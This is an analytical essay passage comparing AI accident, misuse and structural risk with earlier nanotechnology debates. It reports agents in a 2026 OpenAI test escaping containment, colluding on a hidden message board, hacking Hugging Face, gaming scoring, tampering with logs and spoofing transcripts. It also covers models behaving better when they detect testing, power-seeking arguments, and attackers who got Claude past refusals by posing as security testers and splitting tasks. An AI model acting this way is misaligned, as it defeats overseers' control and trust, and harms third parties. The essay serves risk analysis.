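Bengio and colleagues report equally wide disagreement about loss of control. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Those who worry are more often concerned about misalignment than about somebody deliberately directing an AI to escape control.

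The evidence for misuse is more direct. By the end of 2025, criminals were already using AI for fraud and blackmail, and state-linked attackers were using it in cyber operations. But these harms fall well short of catastrophe, and having more direct evidence of misuse does not show that it is the greater long-term danger.

Individual researchers also start from different assumptions. Krueger thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change, rather than a matter of accident or misuse. Bensinger considered the risk of global totalitarianism small but not negligible if researchers first solve the alignment problem. An AI that obeys its users is also easier to misuse, so estimates of both misalignment and misuse risk depend on how well alignment works.

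## Whether the argument against accidents holds for AI

Drexler and his co-authors thought that nobody would build a runaway replicator by accident, because the abilities it needs would take deliberate work, be of no use in a factory, bring their builder no reward and never arise from a fault. An AI system that escaped human control would also need special abilities. It would have to plan over many steps, act without supervision, get into computers without permission and perhaps mislead the people watching it. If the argument held for AI, developers would have no reason to build these abilities and would not produce them by accident.

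### Abilities that nobody specified

To build a modern system, AI developers choose the size of a network, the material it trains on and a measure of success. A training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it scores well, and the developers test the system to find out what it can do. They do not design it part by part, as an engineer would have to design a replicator.

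Training calculates which adjustments will help, while evolution relies on chance errors. But in both, traits that improve the result tend to persist, whether or not anyone intended them. Encrypting a replicator's blueprint would stop it from evolving, but AI has no equivalent safeguard because training depends on small changes that make the system slightly better.

AI models can recognize when they are being tested, an ability their developers did not ask for. In September 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published a joint study of models that secretly break rules. The researchers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Over one OpenAI training run, the share of test cases in which this reasoning mentioned a possible test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The researchers counted only what the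 model wrote down, so part of the rise may reflect a change in how it writes.

The ability matters because developers rely on tests to learn how their systems behave. In the same study, special training cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent. But the researchers found that models broke rules less often when they judged that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

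Developers do decide what a system can reach. A model has no network connection and no computer to run on unless somebody supplies them, much as a nanofactory has no feedstock unless somebody delivers it. This part of the first premise holds for AI, but it gives less protection than it does with nanofactories, because a model that can break into other people's computers might get these resources for itself. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists self-copying among the behaviours seen in research settings, so far only in preliminary forms.

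### What buyers pay for

A factory owner has no use for a machine that forages, like the car that finds its own fuel in the 1991 comparison, but the buyer of an AI system often wants the abilities that would make it hard to control. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps that it chooses itself, and it saves its owner little time if it needs approval for each one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore see strong incentives to build agents rather than mere tools. They expect robots to follow, since many tasks require a machine that can act on the physical world.

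Armed forces also want such systems, whereas Drexler and his co-authors called even the military incentive to build a wild replicator negligible. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the US Department of War's AI platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. Staff can use it to create agents that may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Other AI models run on the department's classified networks.

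Nobody wants a system that ignores its instructions, just as no manufacturer wants grey goo. But a misaligned agent has abilities its developer worked hard to obtain and a goal nobody chose. A developer who left out those abilities would give up the product, and a competitor could sell it instead.

The second and fourth premises therefore both fail for AI. Developers have strong reasons to build AI systems with dangerous abilities, but cannot be sure of giving those systems the right aims.

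### Faults that leave competence intact

The third premise, that a fault does not create complex new abilities, may well be true of AI. A chatbot that invents a court case has failed, much as a corroded car does. But if a system already has complex abilities, a fault in its goal is enough to misdirect them. In the coin experiment, the agent had learned to go to the coin's usual place, and it still got there after the researchers moved the coin.

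Such a fault can start in one narrow part of a system's training and spread to the rest of its behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, describes an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers trained the model further on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none.

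The researchers also tried examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The wider change did not appear, although the code had the same kind of security holes. From the earlier examples, the model had apparently learned something about the sort of assistant that would hide such flaws.

The experiment is limited evidence of danger, because the researchers had selected the eight questions and the rate was much lower on a larger set that they had fixed in advance. Saying alarming things is also very different from acting on them. But the model's answers remained fluent and coherent, so the training had changed its apparent aims without destroying its general competence. A fault in a replicator's tape would be unlikely to do anything similar.

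### Why a wrong goal can look like hostility

Unlike a fire or a broken machine, an AI system that pursues a goal might hide from the people who want to correct it and resist their efforts, because correction would interfere with its goal. This follows from what AI theorists call instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals can give a system the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding correction.

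Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, recalls an early version from a conversation in about 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine with the narrow aim of playing the best possible chess, Minsky noted, could pursue it by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom later described five intermediate goals that would serve a wide range of final ones:

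- staying in existence
- keeping the final goal unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

A machine that is switched off cannot play chess or cure a disease, so a machine with either goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Even if it bore no ill will, the people in charge would face a machine that conceals its plans, gathers resources and evades capture, as a hostile person would.

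Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the two objections they find strongest. The first, from the philosopher Nate Sharadin, is that extreme power may not be useful enough to be worth seeking. Whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternatives, and a moderate amount of power may serve almost as well as a great deal. Seizing control of the world would also have drawbacks, and a specialized method may achieve the goal better than a general one.

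Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have three replies. First, a machine far superior to humans could take over easily, with little downside. Second, extreme power would help with many open-ended goals, such as "maximize pleasure", even if it adds nothing to a limited one such as "have fun tonight". Developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. Third, a capable machine could use several methods at once, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water may be the most important thing they do to stay alive.

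The first reply depends on the machine being far superior to humans. A weaker system that tried to seize power would probably get caught, and a system able to plan would take that into account. Smaller steps, such as gaining extra access or switching off a check, carry little risk even for a weak system. The argument therefore supports worry about minor power-seeking some time before it supports worry about a takeover.

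The second objection is that an AI may not have a single goal to maximize. A system that learns by trial and error may end up with competing habits, each of which takes over in particular circumstances. People seem to make many quick decisions this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such a system can still learn to plan, because planning is useful for so many tasks. Even without planning, training keeps habits that help achieve goals, and some of these may be habits of seeking power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite a mathematical result that seeking power is optimal for most of the reward functions one could train a system on. But that result concerns optimal behaviour, which training rarely produces, so it is suggestive at best.

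They also offer an argument that does not rely on instrumental convergence. If superintelligent aliens able to enslave or destroy humanity were on their way to Earth, and nobody had a sound theory of what they wanted, the situation would be much too dangerous for comfort, even though the aliens might come in peace. Humans need very specific conditions to flourish, and most goals a powerful stranger might have would not preserve those conditions.

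Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the case for a takeover is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They accept that a misaligned system might be less dangerous if it had limited goals or acted only from habit.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence so far comes from an accident during a safety test in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of several of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model did most of this.

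Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had used an unauthorised message board. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

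Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, wrote in a summary of the same title that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators also had to treat the agents' own records with care, because 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

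None of the published accounts describes malice. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. The METR team later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Either motive fits instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the agents broke into another company's computers to get a good score.

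Two of the four premises look particularly weak here. OpenAI was measuring the dangerous skill, so it was not an unwanted extra, though the agents' cooperation on the message board was closer to an ability that nobody had planned for. The agents also failed at their assigned task, which was to pass the test honestly, while showing great competence at something else.

The test resembled the house wired with dynamite because OpenAI was relying on barriers to contain something it knew might be dangerous. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had already missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months and judged it a failure of alignment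 as much as of security.

The incident may prove less than it seems to. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the guardrails on its public products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. If so, the same agents might have got much less far in ordinary use, though a developer's most capable models run first in its own laboratory. OpenAI also chose what the outsiders would examine, asking them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

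The cause is also uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask, among other things, whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour or whether it emerged unexpectedly. Developers may be able to remove the cause if training rewarded the misbehaviour, but they would have more trouble predicting the next case if it emerged unexpectedly.

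### Misaligned systems as insiders

An investigator who suspected an employee of disloyalty would look for secret messages and altered logs. In a policy memorandum published shortly before the Hugging Face incident, Pistillo and colleagues urged the US government to treat AI models in sensitive roles as it treats staff who might betray it.

Official US definitions of insider risk centre on someone who has authorised access to information, networks or people and uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", in a way that harms national security. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, used his access to pass counterintelligence to a hostile state. Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, used his to deny the city administrative control over parts of its own network.

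Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now meet both conditions. Government bodies give them access, and in research settings models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and lied about what they had done. Some have quietly widened their own access. Many of the rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or to "personnel", and so may not cover AI models. The memorandum recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and adding further controls in case it evades both.

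They acknowledge that a model which misbehaves in an adversarial test may not do so at work. They still call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff, which goes too far. A government can threaten a human spy with prison and investigate his debts and friends, but it is unclear what would deter a model. A model could also run as several hundred copies, unlike a human spy such as Hanssen. The definition of insider risk also includes carelessness, so a system can meet it without behaving like a hostile person.

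The comparison is most useful for choosing safeguards. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in a thousand times, both will fail together about once in a million. This reasoning works for worn brakes, and it would work for a replicator whose clock and fuel supply were defective. It does not work against someone who looks for a way past both safeguards. A misaligned system that plans may do the same, so the usual safety margins give much less assurance than they would for an ordinary machine.

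### Bounded services in place of one agent

Drexler himself makes the best case that AI accidents are avoidable. His *Reframing Superintelligence*, published in 2019 by Bostrom's institute at Oxford, applies much of his old reasoning about nanotechnology to AI. He again asks what a useful product needs, and again concludes that it does not need the dangerous part.

Drexler argues that practical tasks have limits. Google's translation system has no aim beyond translating the sentence it is given, and greater intelligence would not widen that aim. It might need to know chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, but that knowledge would not give it plans. Drexler wrote that well-optimised parts of such a system "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination", because training for efficiency tends to remove computing wasted on other matters.

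Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do limited jobs, instead of one all-purpose agent. Some would develop new systems, so the collection could eventually do anything a single superintelligence could. He called the practical incentives for building an all-purpose agent "surprisingly weak".

AI theorists had worried that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that medical research consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, allocating money and reviewing rivals' proposals, and that nobody would be likely to train one machine to do them all as a single task. Laws and institutions also require human oversight at several points, so oversight is part of the work rather than just a delay.

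Drexler accepted that competition would lead people to hand some decisions to machines, as in missile defence and high-speed trading, where people are too slow. But he expected leaders to make the final choice on strategy themselves, because strategy is slower and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

To guard against deception, he would have several different systems propose answers and others criticize them. He thought collusion would be fragile among many systems with different histories and objectives, and easier if the systems were similar and if partial cooperation was enough. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this. There were many agents, which should have made collusion harder, but they shared a test to beat and a way to communicate. The attack went ahead even though about 500 of the agents on the board seem to have stayed out of it.

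Drexler thought some danger would remain. He warned that linked services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. For example, a learning system with internet access and orders to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts might bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. He wrote that the means to control such systems "precludes neither accidents nor abuse". Drexler was one of the people who had used this pair of terms for nanotechnology in 1991. He carried the distinction across to AI, but other AI researchers were already dividing risks into accident and misuse when he did so.

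His argument also kept the weakness of counting reckless builders as abusers. In 2019 he wrote that if safety does not greatly slow development, unsafe development is "best viewed as a bad-actor risk". That label does not fit OpenAI's conduct before the July intrusion well, since the company was testing its models for dangerous skills and failed to act on warnings.

### Whether the market has followed

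The proposal had a mixed reception from the start. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), an early reader who had discussed it with Drexler several times called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

Developers have followed Drexler in selling access to AI as a service, which customers adapt to particular jobs such as answering complaints or checking contracts. But a single general model usually does all of these jobs. Drexler had thought it implausible that training one system by trial and error would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. He expected general ability to come mostly from combining specialised systems. Large language models instead learned translation, programming and much else from one vast body of text, and companies then added trial-and-error training. It has often been cheaper to use a general model for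 a new job than to build a specialised one.

Companies have also given these general models tools and let them work for longer without supervision. Drexler's reasons for expecting otherwise were mostly about efficiency. They apply to translation, but less well where customers pay to avoid giving detailed instructions. A person who wants to make money, for example, may prefer giving an agent an open-ended order to directing a set of separate services. Drexler acknowledged that agents with such goals would present "particularly difficult problems".

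His forecast about military decisions has held up somewhat better. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that AI systems now help identify and prioritize targets in live operations, which is the kind of fast, tactical work he expected machines to take over. These reports do not show that leaders have handed over strategy.

Limited tasks have not been a reliable safeguard either. Each agent in the Hugging Face incident had a test to pass in a separate, closed environment, much as Drexler recommended, but the agents found ways to communicate and went well beyond the test. Drexler could fairly reply that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and that agents built to exploit security weaknesses are very different from a translation program. Still, the incident shows that a task with clear limits may not confine a capable system that looks for ways around them.

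In 1991, Drexler and his co-authors relied on hardly anyone wanting the dangerous machine. Drexler did not expect the same of AI. He wrote in 2019 that so many people wanted to build an artificial general intelligence that somebody probably would "unless actively prevented".

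## Whether AI misuse resembles the abuse of nanotechnology

An AI system can do great harm while under human control if the person controlling it wants to cause harm. Drexler and his co-authors had the same fear about molecular manufacturing, and ranked abuse first among its risks largely because they saw no way for engineers to prevent it. People have now misused AI often enough to allow a comparison, but all the evidence of actual misuse comes from AI, because nobody has ever had a nanofactory.

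### Who the abusers are

In 1991 Drexler and his co-authors worried mainly about governments, because they expected molecular weapons to be too difficult for small groups. A well-documented early case of serious AI misuse also seems to have involved a government. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected a group using its AI model, Claude, to break into other organisations' computers in mid-September 2025. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

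The attackers had built a program that divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People still chose the targets and decided what to steal, so the campaign was clearly misuse.

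Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, and the report included no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account. The company also recommends Claude as a defence against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress how capable attackers have become.

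Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes misuse by a range of people. One case is what the nanotechnology debate calls abuse by domination. A user, probably a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service, had Claude help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the user's request, the part that writes a dossier on any phone number no longer required a warrant.

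The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a University of Cambridge finding that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, among them ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for purposes that included designing explosive devices.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worries most about individuals acting without an organisation. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his warning that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He expects that if many such people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. Joy had much the same fear in 2000. The researcher David Manheim replied to such worries that terrorism is rare because most people do not want to commit it, and those who do seldom have the skill to make a biological weapon. However, AI might give those people the skill they lack.

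### How far the means have spread

Anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot, and this wide access is already affecting computer crime. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to search for security flaws around the clock, and one of their setups found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A lone political hacker attacked European parties using stolen access keys. Anthropic concluded that investigators can no longer assume a state was behind an attack because it was sophisticated.

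These are the most striking cases that one company caught, and it says they are not typical. But Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how well they could organise AI systems to work together, and no longer in technical skill.

AI is particularly well suited to computer crime, because a system that writes and runs programs can carry out most of the attack itself. Physical weapons are harder to make with AI. A nanofactory would turn a design into a finished object with hardly any skill from its owner, but a chatbot supplies only designs and advice, and somebody still has to do the work by hand. Joy claimed that the new means of mass destruction would require only knowledge. If he was right, a chatbot that gives beginners expert knowledge should make them much better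 at laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the ordinary internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had to work out for themselves how to do tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

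Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), and they did so about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

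The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to set one up, obtain the materials and join all the steps together.

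Results from written tests are more alarming. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a 322-question test on solving practical problems in virology. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, and novices with AI scored 28 per cent. Recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent, so the novices did much worse with AI than the AI could do by itself.

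Biologists often attribute such gaps to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing laboratory work, and better chatbots might not help much with that. But the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could remove that obstacle, so the trial is less reassuring about future systems than about those of 2025.

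Anthropic's cases of weapons work are similarly mixed. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing guidance software for a rocket and another reviewing it. They launched a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic judged that Claude had given only limited help, partly because the company's filters had kept the researcher on weaker models. Such work can also help scientists recognise dangerous natural strains, and the published account does not establish that the researcher meant harm, so this may not have been misuse.

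### Attack, defence and what developers can see

Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be much easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it. AI may be giving attackers a similar advantage in computing. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the attackers to replace them. The Russian-speaking operator behind one campaign had AI agents check whether security products recognised his malicious software, and rebuild it until they no longer did. Anthropic concluded that this "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it qualified its claim that attackers could outpace new defences with "at least in theory".

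Defenders can use the same models, as Anthropic did to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. A Google DeepMind manager told The Irish Times that the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is also needed to make a vaccine. But a vaccine has to pass tests and reach millions of people, while a germ spreads by itself, an advantage Joy also saw in self-replicating weapons.

Developers can watch for misuse of the AI models they rent out, because those models run on the developers' own computers. After detecting the 2025 campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and warning victims. The nanotechnology advocates were prepared to give up this advantage, since the sealed laboratories proposed in 1991 would have kept their customers' work secret.

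This advantage ends once the abuser has what he needs. Mali's surveillance system runs on local computers with other AI models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that work offline. An abuser can also take a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public and run it on his own machines, where no developer is monitoring its use.

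### Whether a technical fix exists

Drexler saw nanofactory safety as mainly an institutional problem. AI developers have more technical measures to choose from. They filter suspicious requests, vet people who want the most advanced abilities, and monitor account behavior. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports RAND's view that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. RAND recommends several layers of protection, including limits on access, screening of the materials an attacker would need, detection of misuse, and deterrence.

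Controls on materials have no good equivalent in nanotechnology. A biological attacker may have to order synthetic DNA from a supplier, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that the United States has imposed new rules on such orders. A nanofactory would make its own parts from simple chemicals, so no supplier would see a suspicious order.

The technical measures work only on systems that a responsible developer still controls. In biology, fairly small models trained on specialised data can design new viruses that attack bacteria, so a weapons designer might not need a large company's product. A government could also train its own model, so restraining the most powerful abusers still depends on institutions, as Drexler thought it did for nanotechnology.

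### A tool that can refuse

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* warned that a nanofactory "could build weapons, grey goo, or anything else it was programmed to produce", and concluded that governments should regulate the factories rather than most of their products. Drexler's restricted nanofactory, which could make only a narrow range of things, comes closest to a tool that refuses requests, but it would limit what customers could make regardless of how they planned to use it.

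An AI model can consider what a request is for. Training makes it likely to decline certain requests, but it may accept almost the same request in another context. This is more flexible than a fixed list of products, but also easier to fool. The attackers in 2025 told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences, and each small job they gave it looked harmless without the rest of the plan. In a later case from Iran, Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the user spread the work over smaller sessions.

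A model's refusal also stops an abuser only if he can't get the same help elsewhere. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The company then found that when Claude rejected a request, the platform the applicant was using automatically passed it to other models with looser safeguards.

### Why an aligned system is easier to misuse

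A model that refuses to help a hacker is doing what its developer wants. If the developer, or whoever has taken control of the model, wants the attack to happen, the same obedience makes the model more useful for carrying it out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this argument from the philosopher Simon Friederich. A completely aligned AGI would by definition try to do whatever its operators wanted, which a misaligned one would not reliably do. If a misaligned AGI would be powerful enough to overpower humanity, an aligned one could do it on its operators' behalf.

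Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the definition settles the matter. In principle, developers could align a system with the interests of every being whose interests count morally, and then no one would be left for it to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish a system whose goals match people's present goals from one whose goals keep adjusting as people change their minds. The second is more useful to an abuser, because his plans will change.

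Alignment does not have to mean obedience. An AGI that aimed to resist misuse might well succeed, since it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But few customers want an assistant that resists them. Safety researchers also want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them, and anyone who gains control of a corrigible system can give it a worse goal.

In practice, much therefore depends on how developers align AI systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined whether each of the main alignment techniques would make catastrophic misuse more likely.

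The most common alignment method is training on feedback. In the standard version, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first to score well on those predictions. In a variant called constitutional AI, another AI provides the feedback. Developers generally aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to an attacker, while harmlessness makes it less useful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this training raises misuse risk overall, because a model that had never learned to be helpful would be much less dangerous. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". A small amount of further training can also undo the harmlessness.

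In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, and strengthen it while the model is running. They could strengthen dishonesty or power-seeking just as easily. For now, only people with access to a model's internal workings can do this. That includes its developers, anyone who steals the model and, if the weights are published, anyone who downloads them.

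Research on robustness looks safer. Its goal is to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone gives it strange or hostile inputs, so it could block the tricks users play to get round refusals without giving anyone a new way to redirect the model. But a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to correct.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and acknowledge that they examined only a few techniques. Their case is strongest for designers and thieves, who can use the techniques directly. It is weaker for ordinary users, because the training that makes a model helpful to them also teaches it to refuse some requests. They do not estimate the size of any of these effects, and whether alignment work makes the world safer overall depends on those sizes.

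### When better alignment raises the total risk

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a misaligned AGI would lead to catastrophe with probability 0.2, and an aligned one, through misuse, with probability 0.3. If there is an even chance that developers succeed in aligning it, the total risk is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. If better research raises the chance of success to 0.9, the total becomes 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.29. The research has made catastrophe more likely. If the risk from an aligned system were only 0.1, the same research would reduce the total:

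| Risk of catastrophe if aligned | Total risk, alignment chance 0.5 | Total risk, alignment chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

In general, let p be the chance of alignment, m the risk of catastrophe if the system is misaligned, and a the risk if it is aligned. The total risk is

R = (1 − p)m + pa

and raising p by some amount d changes it by d(a − m). Better alignment therefore lowers the total risk only if a is smaller than m, that is, if an aligned system is less likely to bring catastrophe than a misaligned one.

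The formula also implies that preventing misuse matters more as alignment becomes more likely. When p is 0.9, cutting a by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.9 points, while cutting m by the same amount lowers it by only 0.1.

The calculation simplifies real cases. Alignment comes in degrees, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a partly aligned system could be controllable enough for one catastrophic act of misuse and still might take over later. The calculation also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, though someone who considers dictatorship less bad than extinction could replace the probabilities with expected losses. The values of a and m can also change, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest measures that could lower both, such as independent risk assessments before release, clear legal liability and checks on who is buying access. They do not conclude that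 developers should give up on alignment.

AI misuse partly resembles the abuse of nanotechnology. Phoenix said in 2004 that powerful weapons unable to replicate were a far more serious prospect than runaway replicators, because factories could make such weapons in unprecedented numbers. A replicator that eats everything makes a poor weapon, and so does an AI that ignores its orders. In both cases, removing the danger of an accident leaves a machine that does what its owner wants, even if the owner wants to do harm.

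Leaving the foraging parts out of a nanofactory would lower the total risk, because it would lower the risk of accident without making the nanofactory any better at producing weapons. With AI, the work that prevents accidents may also make the system obey an abuser. Drexler could therefore recommend his precautions against accidents without first asking how likely abuse was, but AI researchers cannot be sure that alignment lowers the total risk until they have some idea of how likely misuse would be.

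## Harms that are neither accident nor abuse

A disaster can happen even if nobody wants to do harm and every machine works as its makers intended. Two companies may each release an AI system too early because each fears the other will release one first, and two governments that both want peace may keep arming until a war begins. AI researchers call this structural risk, meaning danger from the incentives and competition a technology creates.

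### The last step in a causal chain

In a 2019 article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described misuse and accident as the field's prevailing division and argued for a structural view. They objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in an unintended way. Policy then tends to focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for offenders. The chain is often much longer, and they thought there were more opportunities to intervene earlier in it.

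Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to it. Armies travelled to the front on interlocking timetables, so a government that feared an attack had to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and could not mobilise only partly as a precaution. Nobody misused the railways, and they worked as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the idea but does not prove it.

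AI could have a similar effect on nuclear strategy. A country deters a nuclear attack by keeping some weapons that would survive one. If AI became good enough at analysing sensor data to find the country's hidden submarines and missiles, it might feel forced to use them early in a crisis, before it lost them, and the fighting that followed might involve no AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining what would happen if one person behaved differently. Denying a malicious person access to a weapon may prevent an attack, and a more careful engineer may prevent a crash. But in many situations the risk would stay about the same no matter which individual changed. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what finally set it off.

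Their modern example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

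The Uber crash is a weak example of a structural harm, because the victim would probably have survived if one manager had insisted on leaving the brake on. Commercial pressure explains why the engineers took the risk, but they still had a choice, and Krueger would presumably object to calling the result simply an accident. It seems better to treat incentives as a possible cause of accidents and abuses than as a third kind of event. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly do this, treating structure as a "perspective" to add to the other two, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers made structural risks a separate category.

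### How nanotechnology could start a war nobody wanted

The nanotechnology literature had a structural argument two decades earlier. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (about 1997), which was Bostrom's source on arms races, Mark Gubrud took the ideas of arms-race instability and crisis instability from Cold War strategic theory.

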